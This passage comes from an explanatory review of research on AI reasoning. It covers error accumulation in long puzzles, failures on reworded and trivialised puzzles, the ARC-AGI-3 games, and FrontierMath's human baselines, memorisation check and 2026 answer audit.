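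MAKER solved the puzzle without a mistake, although one move took 18 rounds of voting. When the researchers added disks in preliminary tests, the error rate per move stayed about the same. So a move in a tall tower is no harder than a move in a short one when the model gets each move as a separate question. This supports the view that the models in Apple's study failed because the sequences were long.

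Sinha and colleagues tried voting with Gemma3 on the running sum, but it barely helped. One likely reason is that they kept the whole conversation in the model's context, so the same earlier errors influenced every vote.

MAKER is strong evidence about execution but almost none about planning, because the researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. They acknowledge this, and note that their strategy is the one language models most often suggest when they aren't given one.

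### Steps that voting cannot fix

Voting works only when the right answer is also the most common one, and Pushkin and Abbé found in their work on Checker Jumping that it sometimes isn't. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move. On Checker Jumping it made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers of each color it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. On those moves, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

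A move that a model usually gets wrong can make it fail a shorter puzzle and solve a longer one, which the compounding formula can't account for. With one request per move and MAKER's voting rule, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 checkers of each color, none with 15, 96% with 16 and none with 17. The number of moves rises steadily from 224 to 323 over this range, so length can't explain why the model failed with 15 and succeeded with 16. The result depended on whether the puzzle contained a move that this model usually got wrong.

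At the hard steps, the model usually chose the right move but wrote down the new board incorrectly. In a long row of identical red checkers, o4-mini tended to leave one out, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. The disks in the Tower of Hanoi are numbered individually, which makes this kind of mistake less likely. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but did not test it. The hard steps differed between models, so the difficulty doesn't seem to come from the puzzle itself.

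A harness that sends each move as a separate request cannot recover from such a slip. The next request contains a board with a missing checker and no history to show that anything is wrong. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck. Their harness, LEAD, avoids it by asking for eight moves at a time at disputed points, starting some forecasts from the current position and others from the previous one. On the hardest move of the puzzle with 15 checkers of each color, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started from the position just before that move, but every time when it started two moves earlier. Removing the history keeps a model's old mistakes from affecting its next step, but it can also remove context the model needs to get that step right.

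Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, found similar weaknesses in a different task. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, calculate MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a 32-character code. The calculation took 196 tool calls, each depending on earlier results. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four large numbers correctly from call to call. Of the 34 runs with the main provider that produced a code, 21 produced the right one. Another 71 runs stopped or got stuck in a loop before producing any, so only 20% of all runs succeeded, though the total includes some that the researchers aborted during development.

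The failures were again unevenly spread. Seven of the long runs skipped the same eight of the calculation's 64 rounds, while none of the successful runs did. The success rate also collapsed when the researchers removed the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation. MAKER could work without earlier reasoning because each of its prompts restated the full position.

### How well the explanation holds

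Sinha and colleagues argue that the models Apple tested knew the plan because they followed it correctly for many moves. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Apple's program only checked that moves were legal. A list of aimless but legal moves would also have passed for a long time. Lawsen found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of those models, could write a program for the puzzle, which is better evidence that it knew the method.

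The simple formula also fails to predict where the first error comes. Claude's first error came after about 100 moves with ten disks but before move 50 with 12. If every move had the same small risk of error, the first error would come at about the same point in both cases, since both lists are much longer than 100 moves. The model probably changed its approach on large towers and wrote the hasty lists that Chan observed, which would make an error more likely on every move.

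Shojaee and colleagues also saw the collapse at temperature zero, which turns off the randomness. At that setting, DeepSeek-R1 gives nearly the same list of moves each time it receives the same puzzle, and the Tower of Hanoi has only one starting position at each size. The 25 trials were therefore close to one trial repeated 25 times, so independent random errors can't have caused the failures. Errors can still build up, but the failures depend on which steps the model gets wrong, as they did in Checker Jumping.

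*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) offers a theory that doesn't depend on random picks. A transformer, the design behind most language models, uses a mechanism called attention to find the earlier tokens that matter for the next one. The paper proposes that attention is always slightly inaccurate, that these inaccuracies add up over a long task, and that the model produces a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold.

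Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r, and the number q of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this with constant, independent errors for a model that scores 95% on tasks of length 100.

| Length of task | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
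|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 95% |
| 200 | 90% | 53% |
| 400 | 81% | 17% |
| 800 | 66% | 5% |

Accumulating errors thus produce a much sharper drop, without any change in how the model approaches the task. Raju and Netrapalli tested DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models with about 200,000 prompts on eight kinds of task, including a variant of the Tower of Hanoi. They report that assuming constant, independent errors fits the data badly and that their own formula fits most of it well, though it failed completely on one task. The good fit doesn't settle whether the small inaccuracies tend to push in the same direction, as their main version assumes, because a version in which they are unrelated fits about as well.

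None of these theories explains River Crossing, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong at about the fourth crossing. That would mean an error rate of roughly one in four, far too high for occasional slips in a plan the model already knows. Chan's explanation, that the puzzle requires a search, fits better.

Error rates also don't transfer easily from one task to another. If a move in the Tower of Hanoi were as easy as an addition, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 120 steps on the running sum would imply a success rate of about 62% on the puzzle with eight disks. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that the model consistently failed at about that size, even though they asked for only a few moves at a time.

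The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "reasoning". Utsho and colleagues define it as producing a sequence of valid steps from start to goal, with each position consistent with the last. Shojaee and colleagues count carrying out logical steps among the abilities they wanted to assess. Under these definitions, a model that loses its place in a list of 255 moves has failed at reasoning, even if it knows the method. Sinha and colleagues say such failures should not count as an inability to reason, although they define a reasoning task as one that requires both planning and execution.

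Either usage is defensible, but the broad one can easily mislead. A pocket calculator does arithmetic reliably without planning anything, and many good mathematicians make arithmetic mistakes. A model's failure to carry out a long list of known moves is therefore weak evidence about whether it can find an unknown proof.

### Why a proof is different

A finished proof has to be correct in every line, just as a Tower of Hanoi solution has to be legal in every move. But a mathematician reaches the proof through drafts, which may contain many wrong lines as long as the final version leaves them out. The compounding formula holds only if errors are never corrected, so it doesn't apply to this kind of work.

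Correcting errors along the way can make a model far more likely to complete a long proof. Suppose that a proof has 1,000 lines and that a model gets each line right 90% of the time. If it writes the whole proof without correcting errors, its chance of success is 0.9^1,000, which is effectively zero. But if a reliable checker rejects each wrong line immediately and the model tries again, it will finish after writing about 1,111 lines on average, including the rejected ones. Real proofs are harder because a line can be correct and still not help complete the proof. The model may therefore have to abandon long stretches of valid work, which takes time but doesn't make the finished proof wrong.

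Such checkers exist for formal proofs, which are written in a language like Lean so that a computer can check every step. But nobody told the models in Apple's study when a move was illegal.

A problem can also have many different proofs, and a model that tries several approaches needs only one of them to work.

Without a checker, much of this advantage disappears, because the model has to notice its own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve a model's answers and can make them worse. In one comparison, GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% of its own errors, while a much more accurate model fixed only 16.7%, perhaps because its remaining errors were more deeply rooted. *ReflectPO* (2026) measured recovery in tasks with many tool calls. Qwen3-8B, a small model, recovered from about 19% of its faulty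 steps and corrected every error in only about 14% of the runs that contained any. A model writing a proof in ordinary prose without a checker can therefore fail in much the same way as one listing moves for the Tower of Hanoi.

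## Reworded puzzles and unfamiliar games

Language models have also failed questions that take only a step or two, where there is no long list of moves to get wrong. Researchers have produced these failures by changing the details of familiar problems and by giving models games without explaining the rules.

### Changing a familiar problem

The best-known early studies date from 2024. One is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), several of whom later worked on Apple's puzzle study. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. A model that had memorized the originals should do worse on the new versions.

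Some models scored lower on the new versions. Google's small Gemma2-9B, for example, fell from 87% to 79.1%. But new names and numbers made little difference to the best models of 2024. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best, scored 95% on the originals and 94.9% on the new versions. The researchers also concede that the drops are not statistically significant under a test that some of their critics prefer.

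Adding an irrelevant detail lowered scores much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, since small ones still count, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185. With details like this added, GPT-4o fell to 63.1%, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. The extra length did not cause the drop, because o1-preview scored 94% when the researchers added two clauses that did affect the answer.

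Some of the altered problems are less clear than the one about kiwis. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". A reader could reasonably leave out the donated items, because the clause has no other purpose. Both o1 models did so, and the researchers counted it as a mistake.

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun et al., 2024) used an even simpler question. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model has to answer "How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. GPT-4o was right about 65% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 43%, while most other models stayed below 20%.

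The success rate also varied widely between versions of the question. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost never when she had four sisters and one brother. The versions differed in word order as well as in numbers, but neither difference should affect whether a model can solve the puzzle. Asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer would not have helped with the second version, because that answer left Alice out of the count.

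The researchers then asked how many girls there were in the family, which requires the same addition. Even models that had never solved the original question got this right nearly every time. So these models could do the arithmetic and understood the family terms, but in the original question they failed to count Alice among her brother's sisters.

Reasoning models did better. On a harder question about cousins, o1-preview was right almost every time. But on another, about two overlapping groups of colleagues, its success rate ranged from under 60% to over 80% when only one number in the question changed.

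### Famous puzzles made trivial

These changes left the problems about as hard as before. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind and Princeton made problems much easier, and models still did worse. They also tested long, tedious tasks, where errors build up as the last section described. To make the short, easy problems, they collected 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words or numbers in each to make the answer obvious.

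One of the original puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. When two of different colors meet, both turn into the third color. Can they all end up the same color? They can't, because every meeting changes the difference between any two color counts by 0 or 3. If all the chameleons were the same color, the other two counts would both be zero, so their difference must have started as a multiple of 3, but the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4.

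The trivial version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The purple and yellow ones can pair off, so all 47 end up maroon. Gemini 1.5 Pro used an argument about remainders like the one for the original puzzle and answered no. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but it used a similar argument to work out that maroon was the only possible final color and didn't point out that the chameleons could pair off.

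In another puzzle, four people weighing 90, 80, 60 and 40 kilograms have to cross a river with 20 kilograms of supplies. The question is "What is the minimum number of river crossings they need to get across?" In the original, the boat carries 100 kilograms. In the trivial version it carries 300, so everyone can cross at once with the supplies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated the total weight as 290 kilograms and noted that this was within the limit. It then wrote that they couldn't all go at once, and gave a plan with five crossings.

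The table gives the scores of five of the models. For 64 of the puzzles, the team also had a model rewrite the trivial version as a new story with the same logic. In one story, fans of three football clubs replaced the chameleons, and whenever fans of two different clubs met, both switched to the third.

| Model | Famous puzzles (97) | Trivial versions (97) | Trivial versions (subset of 64) | Trivial versions as new stories (same 64) |
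|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 20% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 87% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88% | 60% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 63% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 88% | 74% | 75% | 80% |

Four people checked the answers for material carried over from the famous puzzles. They found it in 32 of o1's 39 wrong answers to the trivial versions and in 30 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 36. Of the 32 from o1, 22 reproduced the original solution almost exactly. This is good evidence that the famous versions caused most of the mistakes.

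The new stories support the same conclusion, since every model did better on them than on the trivial versions. But the improvement was modest. The reasoning model o1 still failed 41% of the new stories, compared with 50% of the trivial versions, and o3's gain of five points was about three puzzles. A new story may still resemble the original closely enough to cause the same mistake. For example, the football fans follow exactly the same rule as the chameleons.

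Malek and colleagues also chose the puzzles in a way that makes failures look more common than they are. They told the people editing the puzzles to check that large models got each new version wrong, and to try another edit if the models got it right. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail on altered puzzles in general, just as the Berkeley problems could not fairly measure o4-mini's ability in mathematics. The new stories had the opposite bias, since the team kept a story only if the model that wrote it could also solve it.

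Even with puzzles chosen this way, the effect was weak in o3, the best model. On the subset of 64, it solved 73% of the famous puzzles and 75% of the trivial versions, so making the puzzles easier no longer lowered its score.

### Likely text or a suspected slip

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation for these mistakes in *Embers of Autoregression*, before reasoning models existed. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in text from the internet, so they expected it to do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even when likelihood has no bearing on which answer is correct.

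They tested this with a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. GPT-4 also did better when the cipher was more common. A shift of 13 places is more than 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but when the same sentence was shifted by 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

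That answer is fluent English with almost no connection to the message. The same mechanism could explain the failures on trivial puzzles. The opening of a famous puzzle is very likely to be followed by its famous solution, and changing one number makes that solution only slightly less likely. People make a similar mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer two, although they know that the ark was Noah's.

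Training models to reason weakened the effect without removing it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study of o1-preview, found that the model did about as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letter of each word with 99.9% accuracy. But its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely, and it tended to use more tokens on the unlikely ones.

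Another possible explanation is that the model detects the change and treats it as a mistake. Someone who types out a famous riddle with one detail wrong has probably misremembered it, and a helpful assistant might answer the riddle they meant. In that case, the model could have solved the altered puzzle but answered the original instead.

One of o1's answers fits this explanation fairly well. In the trivial version of a puzzle about ducks, two ducks are in front of a chicken, two are behind it and one is to its left, so there are five ducks. The model registered the change from the original puzzle but explained it away. It answered three, as in the original, and said that "the chicken" was a duck with that nickname.

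Claude's river crossing looks much more like falling back on familiar text than like correcting a user's mistake. One of its five trips carries the two heaviest people, who together weigh 170 kilograms, far too much for the original boat, so Claude wasn't solving the original puzzle either. Its plan follows the usual solution to another famous puzzle, in which four people with one torch cross a bridge at different speeds. In that solution, the two fastest cross and one comes back, the two slowest cross and the other fast one comes back, and then the fast pair crosses again. Claude did the same with the two lightest and two heaviest people. Malek and colleagues also found o1 using the solution to an unrelated puzzle, apparently because both puzzles involved socks.

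A simple experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could give a model each trivial puzzle once on its own and once with a note that the wording is deliberate and that the model should answer the question exactly as written. If the model was treating the wording as an error, most of its mistakes should disappear. If the familiar text misled it, many should remain. The note might also just make the model read more carefully, so a third version should include only a general reminder to read carefully.

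Mirzadeh and colleagues tried something similar with irrelevant details, showing models eight worked examples in which the correct solution ignored such a detail. The examples should have made it clear that not every detail matters, but Llama-3-8B did no better with them and Phi-3 did slightly worse. This suggests that the models were not just making the reasonable assumption that every detail in a question matters. However, both models are small, and worked examples are less direct than an explicit instruction.

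Some of these failures had disappeared by 2025. Changing the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems did not lower GPT-4o's scores in 2024. Scores on the trivial puzzles also rose quickly, from 20% for GPT-4o to 60% for o1 and 74% for o3. The newest models in these studies, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from the spring of 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how often the leading models of late 2026 make such mistakes.

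*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) still lists inconsistent performance across minor variations as one of three main types of failure, but much of its evidence is also from older models. For example, it says that GPT-4o and o1-mini can solve many standard questions testing whether a model can work out what other people believe, but that small changes easily throw them off.

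### Games without instructions

An altered puzzle still gives the model all the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, made a collection of small computer games to test whether a model could discover rules for itself. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games.

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and in some games can click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. The games avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so knowing a language or culture shouldn't help. They are also turn-based, so quick reactions don't help either. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 for testing.

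According to the foundation, people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that for each game, at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished every level. This shows that each game can be solved without special training, but a typical person may well fail some of them.

The foundation counts both the levels a player finishes and the actions the player needs on first meeting a game. Counting only finished levels would reward players who try everything until something works, which is roughly what the two best entries in a 2025 preview contest did. The winner, a small neural network that learned which actions changed the picture, scored 12.58%. Counting actions penalizes blind searching and can be applied to both people and machines. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves.

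The score for a finished level is

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is roughly the median number for people who finished the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Being faster than people earns only a small bonus, and later levels count for more.

When the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. Squaring heavily penalizes slow play, but it doesn't explain scores this low. The foundation stopped a model once it had used five times as many actions as people on a level, so any level it finished earned at least 4%. Opus 4.6 can therefore have finished at most about an eighth of the levels, weighted by how much each counts.

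The models got these official scores without special tools and with little instruction beyond being told that they were playing a game and should win. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model run Python code to search its record of earlier screens. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that such harnesses mostly help with games their designers have seen, and it left harness-assisted scores out of its official ranking.

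It also concluded that the models had no serious trouble reading the grids. This is less certain, because running code can make a large grid easier to read. *DiG-bench* (2026), which introduces a later test of how well models discover the rules of games, makes a separate comparison using five extra games. These mimic public games from ARC-AGI-3 but use short strings of text instead of grids. In these versions, the best human play no longer took fewer steps than Gemini 3.1 Pro's best run. Part of the original difficulty may therefore have been visual. But the copies were not exact, because some of the puzzles are spatial by nature. The public games are also easier than the private ones.

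### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra closed the gap later in the year. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% on private games in the standard setup, where the model chooses which notes to keep between moves. It scored 99.9% in a second setup that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories.

Keeping this reasoning raised scores far more than having the model think harder. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% in the standard setup and 96.7% in the second. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7% and 98.6%. Much of the remaining difficulty in the standard setup was therefore keeping track of what the model had already worked out.

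In the second setup, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. However, the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, or about $340 per game, while paying a person to attempt a game cost roughly $13.

Astra's notes are further evidence that it learned the rules. It recorded objects, rules and plans in a shorthand it made up as it played. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for changes to two of the mechanisms in one game.

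In another setup, Astra could write and run its own programs. It made tools for each game, including programs to read the board, search for solutions and plan moves. In a maze with guards, it started with a pathfinding program, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize gives no score for these runs, so the effect of the custom tools is unknown. They cannot have been essential, because Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that did not rely on them.

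Astra might also have trained on similar games. The foundation suspects that this happened with its two earlier tests, whether or not developers intended it. While solving a puzzle from one of them, Gemini 3 used the test's number code for colors, which the prompt had not mentioned. Keeping the new games private prevents a model from memorizing them, but developers can still generate and train on many games like them. ARC Prize considers Astra's result real progress in handling unfamiliar tasks, but notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

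An altered puzzle is short and states all its rules, so it mainly isolates sensitivity to wording. ARC-AGI-3 has no wording to misread and is designed to isolate the learning of unknown rules, but a player also has to read the grid and remember what it has tried. *DiG-bench* gives a model the same game with and without the rules, which shows more clearly how much of the difficulty comes from learning them.

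## The Berkeley mathematics meeting and the FrontierMath benchmark

The mathematicians who met in Berkeley were looking for failures, as were the people who edited the trivial puzzles for Malek and colleagues. This makes o4-mini's successes there stronger evidence of its ability, since each was on a problem that a specialist had hoped it could not solve.

### A weekend spent looking for failures

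The "secret" meeting had a public web page, and only its problems were secret. Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* gave the dates, May 17 and 18, named five judges and offered travel money to accepted participants. The organizers wanted research-level problems "resistant to foreseeable AI".

At the time, FrontierMath had three tiers of problems, ranging from advanced undergraduate to research level. In April 2025 Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, found that o4-mini could solve about 20% of these problems. Epoch AI was already collecting problems for a fourth tier, hard enough to challenge professional mathematicians, and offered the $7,500 rewards for them. Suitable problems came in slowly, so Epoch AI held the meeting to finish the set. The participants worked in groups of six and had to be able to solve their own problems.

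o4-mini solved a number theory problem for Ken Ono in about ten minutes. It first tried a simpler "toy" version, and it added to its answer that no citation was necessary because it had computed the "mystery number" itself.

Scientific American calls this answer correct but doesn't explain how Ono checked it. Ono described the question as one that experts would recognize as open, and if nobody had solved it, there was no known answer to compare with o4-mini's. Perhaps Ono had worked out the answer without publishing it, which would also fit the rule that participants had to be able to solve their own problems.

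A bigger weakness is that the published accounts omit the number of problems the groups tried. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe AI's announced successes in mathematics as "a numerator without a denominator". The Berkeley figures also lack a denominator, but their numerator is ten failures. o4-mini solved half the problems if the groups tried 20, and 95% if they tried 200. Even a full count would be hard to interpret, because participants revised their problems after watching the model work on them, and drafts of the same problem are not independent tests.

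The best-known story from the weekend comes from one person, Ono, who worked for Epoch AI as a freelance consultant. OpenAI, which made o4-mini, paid for the benchmark. There is no sign that Ono's consulting or OpenAI's funding changed what happened, and the organizers' immediate interest was in problems that o4-mini could not solve. Asok, another participant, also said colleagues were impressed, so the general picture doesn't depend on Ono's account.

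Yang Hui He, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, compared o4-mini to a very good graduate student but warned that it had mastered "proof by intimidation", because it states everything so confidently that people may stop checking.

The Berkeley meeting is evidence only that o4-mini can solve some problems of the kind posed there. The FrontierMath benchmark is more useful for estimating the model's success rate, because it contains a known number of problems.

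### OpenAI's access to the problems

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced the benchmark, which has hundreds of problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics is supposed to be below 1%. None of the six models tested solved more than 2% of the problems. *Scientific American* took those scores to show that the models "lacked the ability to reason", and many readers drew the same conclusion from the Apple paper.

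The announcement did not at first mention OpenAI. Epoch AI, a nonprofit, explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI planned to withhold. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the arrangement. Epoch AI conceded that it should have been more open with them.

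A company that can see the answers could train its models on them, deliberately or by accident. The original version of FrontierMath's Tier 4 allows a check for this, because OpenAI has access to only 28 of the 48 private problems and Epoch AI withholds the rest. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should do better on those 28 than on the other 20.

Two OpenAI models solved a smaller share of the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see than of those it could not. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 visible problems (18%) and 10 of the 20 withheld ones (50%). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar pattern for the earlier GPT-5 Pro, which solved eight problems over two runs, five of them from the withheld set.

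This is strong evidence that memorized answers did not produce the scores. It can't rule out a small benefit from memorization, because the withheld problems may be easier. It also isn't evidence against practice on similar problems, which would raise scores on both sets.

### How well people do

A score of 20% is hard to interpret without knowing what people would score. Epoch AI held its contest at MIT to find out. About forty specialists and outstanding undergraduates competed in teams, and each team had four and a half hours. They could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI.

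With only 23 problems, small differences in the scores mean little. The model o4-mini solved five problems (22%) and the average team solved a little over four (19%), so the model won by less than one problem. All five problems it solved were among the eight that at least one team solved. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five, which suggests that the same problems are easy for different models, although two models are too few to be sure.

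It isn't obvious which human score to compare with the model's. The average team's score is probably too low, because the harder problems came from topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, and no team had specialists in all four. The combined score of 35% makes up for this, but it counts eight human attempts at each problem and only one by the model. Epoch AI estimated the human score for the contest at 20–30%, between the two.

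The contest also had a different mix of problems from the full benchmark. About 70% of its problems were from the research-level tier, compared with 40% of FrontierMath. Epoch AI adjusted the scores for this, with these results:

| | Average team | At least one of eight teams | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest score | 19% | 35% | 22% |
| Contest score, adjusted for difficulty | about 30% | 52% | about 37% |
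| Actual score on the full benchmark | not measured | not measured | 19% |

Epoch AI's best guess of a 30–50% human baseline for the full benchmark therefore depends on an adjustment that gives o4-mini, the only case anyone can check, nearly twice its actual score. The contest's easier problems may have been unusually easy for their tiers. If the adjustment inflated the human scores as much as it inflated o4-mini's, the human range would be about 15–27%. It may not have, but the possibility makes "above the human baseline" a weak claim for any model scoring in the 20s or 30s.

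Time and background also affect the comparison. The model took about 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while the participants who answered a survey spent an average of 40 minutes on their favorite one. People would probably gain more than the model from extra time. However, Epoch AI chose problems that suited the participants' knowledge, which helped them. On the full benchmark, a number theorist would face many problems from unfamiliar fields, and a model trained on many areas of mathematics would have a large advantage.

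The human baseline depends on how much time people have and whether the problems are in their field. A team given an afternoon solves about a fifth of the contest problems, while specialists given several days and problems from their own fields might solve most of them. Neither figure alone is enough to tell whether o4-mini reasons as well as a mathematician.

### Right answers without proofs

Early in 2025, o3-mini did well on FrontierMath and badly on Olympiad problems. A former contest competitor who noticed this thought the form of the questions explained most of the gap. An Olympiad problem asks for a proof, while a FrontierMath problem asks for an answer that a program can check. Problems with a numerical answer often need a standard idea followed by a difficult calculation, and it is surprisingly hard to write one that needs real creativity. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. With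 Python, o3-mini solved 32% of all the problems it was given and 28% of the research-level ones, so the difficulty tiers that mathematicians had assigned made little difference to its success rate.

Some of the gap also comes from how the model was run. o3-mini scored 11% in Epoch AI's own test, compared with 32% in OpenAI's. Glazer read the reasoning behind the 32% and found that it was far longer than ordinary users could get from the model, and that o3-mini often caught its own mistakes and started again. The people who tried o3-mini on Olympiad problems used a much more restricted system, and might have seen better results with OpenAI's setup.

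Even so, the scores misled people who knew the benchmark well. When OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25% on FrontierMath, Glazer expected it to win Olympiad gold easily. Other models won gold in July 2025, but o3-mini's results had shown that a good FrontierMath score did not guarantee gold.

The rule against guessing does not prevent every shortcut. Suppose a problem asks for the thousandth term of a complicated sequence. A model could compute the first twenty terms, find a formula that fits them and use it to calculate the thousandth. This would not be a blind guess, and the answer may well be right, but the model would not have proved that the formula continues to hold. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, notes that AI had solved only three Tier 4 problems when the tier came out in July 2025. All three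 solutions relied on true assumptions that the models had not properly justified.

### The audit of 2026

A program that checks answers will grade some incorrectly if its reference answers are wrong. When FrontierMath launched in 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues had second reviewers check a random sample of problems, and about 1 in 20 needed correcting. They considered this error rate similar to that of other major benchmarks.

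The true figure was far higher. According to 量子位, OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models, and Epoch AI began an audit. It had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspicious problems, then sent them to mathematicians for checking. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. A month later, Epoch AI released version 2 with these changes:

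| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

The first estimate was probably so low because reading a problem is a poor way to find its errors. Many of these problems take a specialist days to solve, and a reviewer who doesn't fully solve one can easily miss a wrong sign or a forgotten case. Models couldn't help in 2024, when none could solve more than a few of the problems. By 2026 a strong model could attempt them all, and any answer that differed from the official one was a reason to recheck the problem.

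This method misses an error when a model makes the same mistake as the problem's author, because the model's answer then matches the official one. The audit was therefore better at finding errors that had lowered models' scores than errors that had raised them, so scores on version 2 may still be slightly too high.

The $7,500 reward in Berkeley may have unintentionally encouraged errors. When an author's answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly seems to fail, and the problem appears to qualify for the reward. The organizers had judges and reviewers to prevent this. But more than a third of the problems in Tier 4 needed correction or removal, so some of the ten Berkeley problems that o4-mini seemed to fail may also have been faulty.

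### How wrong answers limit a score

If the official answer is wrong for a share e of the problems, the program marks a perfect solver wrong on exactly those problems, so the solver scores 1 − e. With errors in 5% of the problems, a perfect solver scores 95%. Apple's unsolvable River Crossing puzzles capped scores in the same way.

For a solver that is not perfect, let q be the share of sound problems it solves, and suppose that it never happens to match a wrong official answer. Then

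score = q(1 − e)

The table uses an error rate of one third, the share of problems in which Epoch AI's review flagged fatal errors. The last column gives the share of the solver's failures that come from faulty problems.

| Sound problems solved (q) | Score | Failures due to faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 34% |
| 30% | 20% | 42% |
| 60% | 40% | 56% |
| 90% | 60% | 83% |
| 100% | 67% | 100% |

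Faulty problems lower a strong model's score more than a weak model's. They also make strong models seem closer together, shrinking a real gap of 30 points between the third and fourth rows to 20. As models improve, faulty problems account for a growing share of their remaining failures. Someone who studied only the problems the best model failed to solve would learn more about the errors in FrontierMath than about the model's own errors.

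By the same calculation, o4-mini's score of 20% might have been 30% on a test without errors, and the earliest models' 2% might have been 3%. These differences are real but too small to turn a weak result into a strong one, which limits how much the audit can change the account of 2025.

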